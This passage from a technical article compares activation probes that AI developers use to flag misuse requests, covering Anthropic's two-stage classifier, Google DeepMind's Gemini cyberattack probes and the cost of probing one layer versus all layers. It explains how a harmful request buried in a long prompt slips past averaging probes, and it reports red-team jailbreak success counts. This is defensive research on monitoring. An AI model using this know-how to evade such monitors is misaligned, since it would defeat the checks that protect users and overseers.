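During a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05 percent of all exchanges for refusal. Anthropic puts the extra computation at roughly 1 percent.

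The new system's saving in computation is better established than its gain in accuracy. Anthropic describes the new system's refusal rate as 87 percent lower than the original system's 0.38 percent. However, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured only 0.073 percent for their own version of the original system, and 0.036 percent for a two-stage system without a probe. The new system uses about an eighth as much computation as that two-stage system, but refuses slightly more requests.

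Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts against the new system (0.005 per thousand) and 13 in 695,000 against the older one (0.019 per thousand). But a single discovery is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand, so these counts alone do not prove that the new system is more robust.

Anthropic has kept the two-stage design for later models. SC Media reported in June 2026 that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 first screen its activations and then use a classifier for the final decision. False alarms remained a problem. When the safeguards trigger on some topics, a less capable model answers instead, which Anthropic said happened in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that had cut biology-related switches to that model by about 85 percent in testing. In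 its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, Anthropic still expects the classifiers to block some harmless uses.

### One middle layer of Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes on a single layer, halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their paper, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, does not give the layer's number or a reason for choosing it, and it reports no comparison with other depths. The results show that a middle layer can work, but not that it works better than other layers.

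Their main problem was input length. Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, and a harmful request may take up only a few of them. Suppose ten tokens score 5 and the other 999,990 score −1. The average is −0.99994, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

Taking the highest token score would catch the request, but a long prompt has many more chances to produce a high score by accident. The probe Kramár and colleagues selected averages the scores in every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. If all tokens had equal weight, a run with one token scoring 5 and nine scoring −1 would average −0.4, while a run of ten tokens scoring 5 would average 5. The actual probe uses ten sets of learned weights, so some tokens count more than others.

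The table compares several classifiers. All the probes read the same layer, and only one of them had long prompts in its training data:

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe, learned weighted average | 87.9% | 0% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax probe, highest token scores | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
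| Selected probe, highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

How a probe combines tokens matters a great deal, even at a fixed depth. The linear probe may look worse than it should because the researchers had tuned their training procedure for larger probes. Training on long prompts solved most of the attention probe's problem but made training 22 times as expensive.

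The weighted error in the last column covers nine test sets, including short prompts and conversations. It counts the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as much as the rate of missed attacks. The false positive rate on legitimate security questions counts less than half as much as the rate of missed attacks, because the researchers were willing to flag some of these questions.

As at Anthropic, the best results came from combining a probe with a language model. The probe classifies the prompts that are clearly misuse or clearly benign and sends the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When it sent about 8 percent of prompts to Gemini, the combination had a lower error than either classifier alone, although the margins of error were wide.

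Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. They do not disclose which layer the deployed probes read or which of the designs Google chose. They list probes on every layer among the approaches they did not test.

### What reading every layer costs

Reading every layer costs almost nothing extra in computation. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, has 80 layers of width 8,192. A linear probe on one layer needs 8,192 weights, and one on every layer needs 80 × 8,192 = 655,360. Each weight takes about two arithmetic operations per token, as does each of the model's 70 billion parameters:

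| | Weights | Operations per token | Share of the model's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on one layer | 8,192 | 16,384 | 0.00001% |
| Probe on all layers | 655,360 | 1.3 million | 0.0009% |
| The model | 70 billion | 140 billion | 100% |

A nonlinear probe on one layer can have more weights than a linear probe on every layer. Kramár and colleagues' probes first convert each activation vector into 100 numbers. On a model of width 8,192, that step alone would need 819,200 weights.

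Using one layer instead of all 80 saves money mainly on storing activations. At two bytes per number, one layer of this model produces about 16 kilobytes per token, and all 80 produce 1.3 megabytes. A prompt of a million tokens would therefore take 16 gigabytes for one layer and 1.3 terabytes for all of them. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk when training single-layer probes, so that researchers can try many designs without rerunning the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues instead recompute the activations during training, because moving them out of the processors' fast memory takes longer than computing them again.

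A deployed linear probe avoids most of this burden. Its score is a sum over layers, so the system can add each layer's contribution as soon as the model computes it and then discard the activations. If different processors run different layers, each has to pass on only one number per token.

A probe on a middle layer could also stop the model early, but this saves little computation in the model that answers the user, because nearly all requests are harmless and need the remaining layers. If all prompts were equally long and the system refused 0.05 percent of them halfway through the network, it would save 0.025 percent of the computation spent on reading prompts. Early stopping is more useful in a second model that runs only as a monitor. If the monitor needs only the first half of its layers, it uses about half as much computation on every request.

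### When one layer has to be enough

A developer has to choose a depth if the misuse classifier can read only one layer. If it can read every layer, training determines how much weight each one gets. Reading several layers is a compromise that takes less compute than reading all of them, as with the six-layer probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained to detect deception.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, provide a small comparison of depths for misuse. They trained probes to detect malicious requests and tested them on collections of requests that the probes had not seen in training. They describe their layers as about two thirds of the way through the network, but the layers they list for Llama 3.1 8B are 27 and 31 of 32, or relative depths of 0.84 and 0.97. They also tested the effect of appending an instruction to classify the request as malicious or benign.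 The table gives AUROCs averaged over four ways of combining tokens:

| Model | Layers compared | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27, 31 | 0.939, 0.928 | 0.951, 0.946 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27, 31 | 0.956, 0.949 | 0.957, 0.954 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 40, 47 | 0.950, 0.921 | 0.961, 0.948 |

The earlier layer does better in all three models, and the instruction more than halves the gap. An irrelevant sentence about the ocean narrowed the gap even more in Qwen and Gemma, so the effect can't be fully explained by the instruction making the last layers prepare a verdict. Both layers are late in Llama, so the comparison there suggests avoiding the very end of the network but doesn't show whether the middle would be better still.

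The best layer for one model may also be a poor choice for another. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) trained probes to detect a different problem, false statements that a model produces by mistake. The best relative depth was 0.09 in GPT-2 Small, 0.25 in Pythia 6.9B and 0.85 in Qwen2.5 7B. Some of this spread may be noise, because the paper used the test scores to choose the best layer.

A developer who can deploy a probe on only one layer should therefore compare several depths on the specific model, at the false positive rate planned for deployment, and repeat the comparison after further training. Training a separate probe on each candidate layer is more reliable than comparing layers by their weights in an all-layer probe. Pasad found that learned layer weights were only a rough guide to how well each layer performed in speech models. Training separate probes also takes little compute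 if they are linear.
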